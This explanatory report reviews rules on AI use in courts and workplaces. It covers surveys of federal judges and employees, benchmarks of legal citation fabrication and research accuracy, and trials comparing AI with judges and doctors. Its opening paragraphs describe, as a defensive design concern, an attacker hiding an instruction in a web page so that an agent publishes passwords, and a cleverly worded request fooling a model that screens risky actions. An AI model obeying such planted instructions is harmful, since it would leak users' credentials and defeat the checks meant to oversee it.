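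Some of Convictional's limits are security measures that would make sense even if an agent never made an honest mistake. Convictional does not allow an agent that can act without approval to have both access to passwords and the ability to post to the public internet. Otherwise, an attacker could hide an instruction in a web page and get the agent to publish the passwords.

The developers leave most of these choices to their customers. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions, and Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other connected software.

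A written rule works only if the employee sets up the agent to follow it. AWS recommends building the limits into a checkpoint between the agent and the company's systems, so that the agent can't make a payment until someone approves it. It also recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model to decide which requests are risky, because a cleverly worded request could cause a model to classify a dangerous action as harmless.

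## Surveys of judges, workers and the public

Many judges have AI rules for their own staff that they have never published. To learn about these rules, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). They received 112 replies (22.3%). Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who complained that the federal judiciary had no standards on AI, is a co-author. Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, as far as the team knows, nobody had surveyed a random sample of federal judges about AI before.

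### What federal judges allow in chambers

Of the 108 judges who described their AI policy for their law clerks and other staff, 20.4% formally prohibit AI, 17.6% discourage it without formally prohibiting it, 33.3% permit it and 24.1% have no official policy. The remaining five have no staff.

| Policy for chambers staff | All judges | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI formally prohibited | 20.4% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
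| AI permitted, with or without encouragement | 33.3% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 33.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 14.3% |

Bankruptcy judges prohibit AI far less often than other judges. They are more likely to have no official policy, not more likely to permit it. The gap also depends on very few people, since only two of the about 30 bankruptcy judges surveyed prohibit AI, and four more would have raised their figure to 20%.

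Judges' general outlook on AI doesn't explain well which of them ban it. Magistrate judges were the most optimistic about AI in the courts (46.7%, with 30% concerned), yet over a quarter of them ban it. Half of the bankruptcy judges were concerned, but hardly any ban it. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at up to 9 percentage points. That accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for the judges who didn't answer, who may have ignored the email because they dislike AI or because they didn't want to admit using it. The share of the whole sample that bans AI would be about 36% if 40% of the judges who didn't answer ban it, and about 12% if only 10% do.

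### Research but not drafting

About 40 judges added a comment on how their chambers use AI. The comments show that judges with very similar rules chose different labels for them. Here is one judge from each group:

| Label the judge chose | Staff may use AI for | Staff may not use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | Most work | Generating orders, opinions or communications |
| Permitted | Research | Reasoning or writing |
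| Discouraged | Research, if they verify the sources independently | Anything else |
| Formally prohibited | Legal research in Westlaw | Anything else |
| No official policy | Research in Westlaw or Lexis | Drafting |

The fourth judge counts toward the 20.4% who prohibit AI and the second toward the 33.3% who permit it, although their clerks can do much the same things. The survey therefore probably overstates how much federal judges disagree. Some do differ in substance, since one forbids using AI for research or drafting, while another lets staff and lawyers use whatever tools they like as long as the cases are real and the arguments have merit.

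Judges' reported use of AI fits the common rule. Thirty percent use it for legal research, but only 1.8% use it to draft documents that they file in cases. Another 1.8%, or two judges, said they use AI to "make decisions", which would break nearly every written policy for judges. The questionnaire didn't ask what they meant, and with numbers this small, the result could be due to mistaken clicks.

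Judges' comments suggest that concerns about authority and skills, more than about catching errors, explain why using AI for drafting worries them more than using it for research. A missed precedent is so hard to spot that a concern about errors should make research at least as worrying. One judge wrote, "We make the decision. We write the opinions," which is an argument about who has the authority to judge. Others worried about skills. One judge, whose spouse teaches, pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030.

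Judges also trust AI more when it comes from a company whose databases they already use. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, by 38.4% of judges, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. One judge who isn't yet allowed to use the AI tools in these databases wants to because "I can trust them to find real cases". That trust is only partly justified, since the 2024 tests described earlier found false answers from both database companies' products. Another judge's clerk asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used.

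One judge let the clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. Afterward, the judge and clerks agreed that the risks of using AI for case research and decisions outweighed the benefits, and the judge formally banned AI for both. This is a rare example of a ban that followed a test, but it is hard to learn much from it because the judge didn't say what went wrong, how often, or whether the clerks had compared the tool's mistakes with their own. Another judge specifically permits CoCounsel.

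### AI at home and at work

Judges who use AI in their private lives are more likely to use it for work. To measure the link, Jaitley and colleagues sorted 108 judges into a grid by how often they use AI in each setting, from never to daily. They then compared the number of judges in each cell with the number they would expect if the two habits were unrelated. A statistic called chi-squared (χ²) adds up the differences, and Cramér's V converts it to a scale from 0, for no link, to 1, for a perfect one:

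V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of judges, 108, and k is the number of frequency categories, 5. The result was 0.355, which the researchers call a moderate link and which implies a χ² of about 54. Chance alone would almost never produce a link this strong, but that estimate is rough because the 25 cells average only about four judges each.

V compares a judge's own use of AI at work and at home and leaves out what the judge lets clerks do, so it can't show that judges relax their rules once they get to know AI. The influence could also run the other way, with judges trying AI at work and then using it at home, or an interest in technology could lead to both. Some judges who know AI well still keep it away from their cases. One who asks it questions every day wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases." Courts could test whether familiarity matters by giving tools and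 training to a random group of judges first and seeing whose rules change.

Even the figures for use at work are unreliable. About half the judges said they don't use AI in their work, but 15 of them had said in an earlier answer that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Another judge reported using no AI tools but said that their spouse does and passes on the research. Judges may know even less about their clerks' use of AI, and a few said they didn't know whether their staff used it.

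### Thirteen early adopters

In late 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), working with the Thomson Reuters Institute, interviewed 13 state and federal judges in 10 states for about an hour each. It chose judges who were already using generative AI. According to NCSC's 2026 report, *Judicial use of generative AI*, all 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Thomson Reuters sells AI to courts, so it has an interest in showing that judges can use it responsibly.

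These judges mostly give AI low-risk work, such as planning training events, drafting speeches and transcribing meeting notes. Some go further and have it summarize filings, suggest questions for oral argument or draft an opinion after they have decided the case. Several compared AI to a judicial intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it limits what judges can learn from the tool.

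Several of the 13 avoid AI for legal research because checking the results took as much time as the AI saved. They do the opposite of many judges in the Northwestern survey, who allow AI for research but forbid it for drafting. Both rules can make sense, since a judge who has already reached a decision can check a draft against it, and a judge who insists on writing every opinion personally may still want help finding cases. But the disagreement makes it hard to argue that either task is obviously safer.

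In a 2025 survey of state courts, only 17% of judges and court professionals said their court was using generative AI (Thomson Reuters, 2025). Warren (2025) reports that some of the courts didn't allow AI at all.

### Workers who break the rules

Employers' written policies mostly restrict data and tools. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of whether staff obey them. The University of Melbourne team, partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

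Among employees who use AI, 48% said they had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool. More than half had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

The most striking result concerns bans. Uploading sensitive material was most common where the employer had banned generative AI:

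| Employer's policy on generative AI | AI users who had uploaded sensitive material |
|---|---|
| Banned | 67% |
| Guided by a policy | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the figures don't establish that. The percentages cover only people who use AI, so they don't count employees who obeyed a ban and stopped using it. Take two hypothetical firms with 100 employees each. At the firm with no policy, 60 people use AI and a third of them upload sensitive data, which makes 20 people. At the firm with a ban, only 20 still use AI and two-thirds of them upload sensitive data, which is a higher percentage but only about 13 people.

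Uploads could also have prompted the bans, as happened at Samsung after employees pasted in source code. The survey counted any past upload of such material, so some respondents may have done it before the ban. Only 6% of employees surveyed reported a ban, so the 67% figure comes from a small and unusual group. The finding still shows that some people ignore bans, which matters if a single leak can do serious damage.

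More recent figures come largely from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organizations around the start of 2026 and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. In May 2026 the career site Resume Now surveyed 1,020 employees and found that 76% used AI tools they had obtained themselves, while only 21% had clear guidelines tailored to their work (HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*). Using your own tool breaks a rule only if your employer has one, so we can't tell from these surveys how many employees broke a rule.

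Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports on a survey co-run by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The survey's definition of sabotage included deliberately doing bad work to make AI look useless, but also pasting company information into an unapproved chatbot, so it would cover the Samsung employees who leaked source code.

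Some managers don't enforce their company's AI rules. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey in which three-quarters of the employees who used unapproved AI had given it possibly sensitive information. Of those, 57% said their direct manager knew about the tools and supported their use. A company's written ban may therefore be much stricter than the rule its staff work under.

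All these figures depend on people admitting to things that could get them fired, so they may be too low. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered them a chance at a longer contract if an evaluator liked their work. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance suffered. Employees who will do worse work to avoid looking dependent on AI may also understate their use of it in a survey, even an anonymous one.

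### Jobs the public would keep for people

Few people want AI kept out of important decisions entirely. When Gillespie and colleagues asked workers how to divide managerial decisions, such as those on hiring and pay, between people and AI, 45% chose three-quarters human and one-quarter AI, and 29% chose an even split. Only 14% wanted people to decide alone. It isn't clear what a one-quarter share of a hiring decision would mean in practice, but most respondents evidently wanted a person in charge, with some help from AI.

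Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested whether such views depend on how good the AI is. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a selection of jobs twice, first for the AI available at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost. The share of occupations that the public would hand over to AI rose from 30% to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that support for AI as an aid to human workers was already about 94% and hardly changed.

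So many objections do fall when people imagine a better AI, but about 12% of occupations stayed off-limits on moral grounds. Friis and Riley measured this with a scale from 1 to 7 for how far people find it inherently wrong to use AI in a job, whatever the benefits. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores:

| Occupation | Moral repugnance (1–7) |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
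| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

Administrative law judges, like the Nevada referees, settle disputes within government agencies, such as those over benefits. Their high score supports the idea that people object to machine judges on principle, and the score for therapists is consistent with the Illinois therapy law.

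The study has some weaknesses as a test of that idea. The imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so it's unclear which change changed people's minds. The same people gave both ratings, and some may have raised the second because the question seemed to invite it. The 23,570 ratings average only about 25 per occupation, so the ranking of therapists above judges isn't meaningful. People were also rating the replacement of a whole occupation, while most court and company rules concern single tasks. Riley adds that it's easy to accept automation as a thought experiment, and people may be less comfortable when it happens.

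### Whether an AI judge seems fair

In two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had people read descriptions of legal proceedings and rate how fair they were. Some descriptions had a human judge and others an AI. On average, people rated the proceedings with a human judge as fairer.

The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges shrank if the AI let the litigant speak at a hearing and if its decision was easy to understand. Participants saw an AI judge that offered both as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They also preferred human judges more because they expected them to be accurate and thorough than because they felt only a person could listen properly. That suggests a reliable AI could close more of the gap, contrary to what one would expect from Weizenbaum's principle. But the experiments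 predate ChatGPT, and none of the participants had a case of their own at stake.

Other evidence is less favorable to AI judges. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* argues that the more a court uses AI, the less people see its ruling as law. Michigan News Source, citing NCSC's annual public survey, reports that Americans don't trust AI with courtroom decisions. These views can be compatible with the experimental results, since someone might accept that a particular AI hearing was fair and still not want machines to replace judges.

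### Stated reasons and real ones

Many practical objections to AI are really moral ones, according to *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post about research by de Mello and colleagues. The researchers found that people who moralize about one use of AI tend to moralize about others, from art and romantic companions to legal tools. Those with higher moralization scores later used AI less, even when it would have helped them.

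That is plausible for some people, but someone who sincerely believes that AI is unreliable will also object to it in many areas at once. *Why (not) use AI?*, a 2025 study that sorted people's written explanations, found that 22% of the explanations about an AI lawyer appealed to a rule or value instead of weighing costs and benefits. The share was 30% for an AI elementary school teacher, the highest of the uses tested. Most people therefore didn't present their view of AI lawyers as a matter of principle, though they may have felt it was one.

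Friis and Riley partly avoid this problem because they varied the AI and checked whether the answers changed. The survey of federal judges asked each judge only once. One judge wrote of being unlikely to use AI "until I can count on it to not make stuff up". That may be right, or the judge may find another objection once the tools stop inventing cases. Researchers could find out only by surveying the same judges again.

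## Controlled tests of AI on legal tasks

Judges who keep AI away from their cases often say it makes things up, and most court rules for lawyers address the same problem. Researchers have measured how often this happens by testing models on set legal tasks and checking the answers. The best recent models rarely invent a legal source, especially if they can search. They much more often omit something important or misread a real case, and few court rules deal with omissions.

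### How often models invent cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The responses contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

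The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

A lawyer can get into trouble over a single fake case, so the rate per brief matters more than the rate per citation. If each citation has the same chance p of being fake, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fake with this probability:

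1 − (1 − p)²⁰

That comes to 22% at the mid-2024 rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate. In practice, fabrications probably cluster, because a model that knows little about a topic may invent several cases on it. Clustering would mean that fewer briefs contain fabricated cases, but that each affected brief contains more of them.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. An obscure case may fit the argument better, but it's harder to look up without a paid database. Checking citations can therefore take more work even if the fabrication rate stays the same.

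The test could overstate the risk because the researchers based their prompts on real filings that contained AI fabrications, which favors topics on which AI had already failed. It could also understate the risk, because the count leaves out real cases that don't support the argument, and the prompts lay out the facts in an orderly way. Lou and Shin suspect that models hallucinate more when people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday language or start from a mistaken idea of the law.

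The experiment also covers only free default models, none from 2026, and its description mentions no search tool. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November study of 33 models on Thai law, helps fill both gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the statute sections they cited from memory. At that rate, about 4% of documents with 20 citations would contain at least one invented section. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. Some small models seldom or never used the tool and still invented up to 24% of the sections they cited.

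American case citations are probably harder for a model to get right from memory than citations to statutes. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, and the same statutes appear repeatedly in the training text. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models make errors on facts that appear only once in that text, models should invent fewer statutes than cases.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on American law. The models could search the web and CourtListener and read what they found. In 4.3% of runs, the answer failed only because a link was invalid or didn't lead to the cited authority. This figure doesn't measure how often models invented cases, because a bad link can belong to a real case and because it excludes answers with bad links that also failed for other reasons. Most failed answers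 had problems unrelated to links.

All these rates depend on the database the researchers check citations against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked citations in AI-written text against a national registry of court decisions, and between 15% and 21% seemed to be fabricated. Ten weeks later, the researchers rebuilt the registry data and checked the same text again, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. Most of the "fabricated" cases were real ones missing from the first version. The ranking of the four AI systems also changed. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by using Westlaw as well as the free database. A court clerk who checks only a free database could accuse a lawyer of inventing a real case.

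### How well AI catches the errors

The Supreme Court of New South Wales forbids lawyers to leave the verification of AI output to another AI tool, and New York's court staff must verify citations without AI. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI does this checking. They took excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries, most of them wrong, of what real cases had held, and asked AI systems with search tools to find the errors.

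The table gives the share of errors that two of the systems found.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation altered by a word or two | 95% | 72% |
| Case doesn't support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 ran in the researchers' own software and Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the columns compare whole systems, not just models. Limited access partly explains the poor results for page numbers, many of which appear only in Westlaw or Lexis.

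GPT-5 caught every fake case, so it makes little sense to ban AI from checking only whether a case exists. A ban makes more sense for checking what a case held, where even GPT-5 missed about one error in six. Errors of this kind are also the most likely to mislead a judge, because the citation leads to a real case.

The models also raised false alarms. About 59% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were fine, compared with 24% for Opus 4.8. The share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A lawyer can clear up a false alarm in Westlaw in a minute, but a self-represented litigant without a subscription may have to leave out a good case or cite it without checking it.

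Liu and colleagues also list 17 mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or volume 216 instead of 276. The wrong volume number would probably have counted as a fabrication if ChatGPT had written it, because it didn't match the case name. The researchers didn't calculate an error rate for the lawyers. Unlike an invented citation, one with a typo usually still lets a reader find the right case.

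### Missing and misread law

Many federal judges let their staff use AI for research but not for drafting. But in *Legal Research Bench*, even the best model answered fewer than half of the research questions completely and correctly.

The benchmark's 413 questions cover areas such as criminal, family and health law. Practicing lawyers wrote a model answer for each question and a checklist, averaging about nine points, of what a correct answer must contain. A response passed only if it met every point and all its sources were verified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions and the weakest on 12.6%. Without search tools, the best result was 8.7%.

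An answer passes only if it gets every point on its checklist right. A model with a 91% chance of getting each of nine points right, independently of the others, would therefore pass only 43% of the time. Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available credit, but the missing credit was often for something important. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, which include the main legal conclusion. Many other answers left out a statute or a controlling decision.

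The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities and 29.9% of the rest. Working longer didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5% of the time, while Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 calls. A lawyer therefore can't judge the quality of the research by how many searches the software ran.

Nobody gave the same questions to lawyers under the same conditions, so it's unclear whether 42.9% is worse than a typical associate would manage. The lawyers who wrote the questions spent about four hours on each, including review. When three lawyers marked a sample of responses, they agreed on 83.4% of the individual points, so some of the failures are debatable. The results are already dated, since Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.8.

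One cause of bad research is a model's tendency to give an answer even when it has found nothing suitable. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a judge cites a case and summarizes its holding, meaning what that court decided, in parentheses. The model sees the passage without the summary and must pick the right one from five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six text-generating models, got 88.2% right.

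Demir then added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the passages with a similar one from another case. The six models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had the highest. A lawyer who asks for authority on a point that has none could get a real case that holds something else.

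These rates probably don't describe the best current models. Demir mostly used small, cheap models at the lowest reasoning setting available and didn't let them search. No people took the altered test, and a lawyer given only a short passage might also guess. In practice, though, a lawyer would open the case and read it.

Demir also tested a cheap safeguard, which was to accept Gemini's answer only if a "decision model" agreed with it. A decision model gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The safeguard cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. But the system also sent 12.7% of passages to human review even though the correct holding was on the list, up from 3.0% with Gemini alone. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup. It probably is worthwhile for a brief that could lead to sanctions.

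A second model can also reject correct answers. Jev, the most cautious decision model in the study, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages where none was correct, but it rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that had one.

Products made for lawyers have had similar problems. In the 2024 tests of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools described earlier, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models did worse at the time. Lou and Shin cite rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal cases. These figures still appear in arguments over court rules, but they come from models that few lawyers use now and shouldn't be treated as current error rates.

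The law firm Linklaters has linked a rule on AI use to its own test results. In October 2023, the best of four models scored 4.4 out of 10 on the firm's English law questions. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 in the next round. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision, because they were sometimes wrong and lacked nuance. Most of the rules described so far cite no such test.

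### What happens when people use the tools

Benchmarks don't include the person who is supposed to check the AI's work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

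A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a commercial product that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues recruited 127 students from two law schools. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Michigan Law (2025). The six tasks included a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

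LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both AI tools tested substantially improved the work on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 34% to 140%, according to Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*, but accuracy results were mixed.

The trial also measured hallucinations in work done without AI. Students using Vincent made up sources or facts about as often as students with no AI, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Those using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but introduced new hallucinations. So a retrieval tool like Vincent might let a firm work faster without adding fabrications, while a chatbot without retrieval might not. Most court rules treat the two alike, though some exempt Westlaw and Lexis.

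This evidence also weakens the argument that AI should be banned from drafting because it drafts badly. People with the tools generally wrote better documents than people without them. But the participants were students, and a senior litigator might gain less. Because they were in a study, they may also have checked the output more carefully than a tired lawyer facing a deadline would.

Another trial tested whether AI weakens the skills that law school is meant to teach. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 Minnesota students four tasks in sequence, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. The students first wrote a memo synthesizing the law from a package of materials. In later tasks, they applied the law and revised an analysis. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved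 overall performance by nearly 60%.

Students who had used AI early on also did better later without it, as Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Schwarcz thinks AI helped them understand the legal framework. If so, a firm that tries to protect trainees' skills by banning AI could leave them with a poorer grasp of the law. Schwarcz also warned of risks in using AI to revise work, so the stage at which a trainee uses it may matter. But a short sequence of tasks can't show the effects of relying on AI for five years, which is what people who worry about skills have in mind.

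A few studies compare AI directly with lawyers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind contracts students ask, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. Over 2,918 comparisons, they preferred AI answers to those of other professors 75% of the time. Preferred answers aren't always more accurate, but these judges were experts in the subject. According to the law professor Nancy Rapoport, an older study found AI better than experienced lawyers at reviewing nondisclosure agreements. That study was by LawGeex, which sold contract-review software and so had an interest in the result.

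### AI and federal judges on the same case

Deciding a case is the task courts reserve most strictly for humans, and experiments have compared AI with judges on it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was appealing a war crimes conviction. The researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent (earlier decisions on the same point).

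Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. Judges in the same experiment were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. They tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. This time, judges and AI models decided which state's law should govern a lawsuit, a technical matter with fairly clear rules. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

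On one reading, the AI did the job better, because a defendant's charm shouldn't decide an appeal and two people with the same case should get the same result. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, ought to welcome AI judges. Kieffaber imagines a new country in which a model called Judge.AI decides every case and can give advisory opinions. Someone planning a business deal could ask it beforehand whether the deal was legal, a question few human courts will answer.

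The opposite reading is that the judges were exercising judgment. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they often write flexible standards that judges can adapt. The follow-up counted any departure from the law as an error, even though a flexible standard may allow some departures. Posner pointed out that students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, the students hadn't yet learned when a rule leads to a bad result.

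The war crimes experiment shows that sympathy moved the judges but not why, so it can't settle which reading is right. A judge who goes easy on a sympathetic defendant may have noticed something the rule doesn't cover. The same judge may also sympathize more with people from a similar background, a bias the law is meant to exclude. The choice-of-law results are harder to defend as wise, at least where judges got the facts wrong.

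*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides much broader evidence on rigidity. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against fairness, whereas the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

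The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. That is normally a virtue, since the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on which judge hears it. But if every court used the same model, its misreading of a law would affect every similar case. When judges disagree, higher courts have a reason to revisit the question.

Different models also disagree. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A court that replaced its judges with AI would have to pick a model, and that choice could decide a large class of cases in advance.

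Even a single model can be inconsistent when the law is unclear. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* compares Posner and Saran's result with a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that models often changed their answers to hard legal questions when given the same facts and law. The results probably differ because Posner's follow-up used questions with clear answers, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used close calls. Judges spend much of their effort on close calls and often leave routine questions to clerks. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for working out what a contract or statute means.

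On clear legal questions, these experiments don't support the idea that courts reserve decisions for human judges because AI is worse at making them. In the April lecture, Posner said that when the two sides are evenly matched, a person should "flip the coin", because people can then argue about the result. That is part of the case for a human judge on close questions, and no benchmark measures it. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes without being replaced, and thinks AI could take over decisions first in private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform for arbitration.

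## Controlled tests of AI on medical and office work

Most medical rules let AI contribute to a decision as long as a doctor makes it. To test that arrangement, researchers have to compare a doctor working alone, a doctor working with AI, and AI working alone. In recent trials, AI help usually improved doctors' answers, but doctors ignored a lot of good advice and followed some bad advice. There is much less evidence that patients end up healthier.

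### Doctors with and without AI

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on medical questions with and without a language model. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor accepted the correction 64% of the time.

An older trial suggests that a doctor using AI can do worse than the AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written up each case in advance, whereas in a clinic somebody has to decide what to ask the patient and what to examine.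 *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly helped doctors with patient care tasks.

Omissions are a problem in medicine as well as in law. The first version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, and about three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions. The best models still gave safer advice than generalist doctors.

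People can do much worse at medical assessment with AI than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), at Oxford, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Lou and Shin made a similar point about tests of legal advice.

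The strongest evidence for removing a person from part of a medical task comes from breast cancer screening with image-reading software rather than a language model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted the images by risk, and only one radiologist read most of those rated low. Screening this way detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial supports using fewer radiologists but did not test screening without any, since at least one still read every image.

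### The clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for an alert the officer must read before continuing. The officer can still ignore the advice. The person does the work and the AI reviews it, whereas most rules are written for the reverse arrangement.

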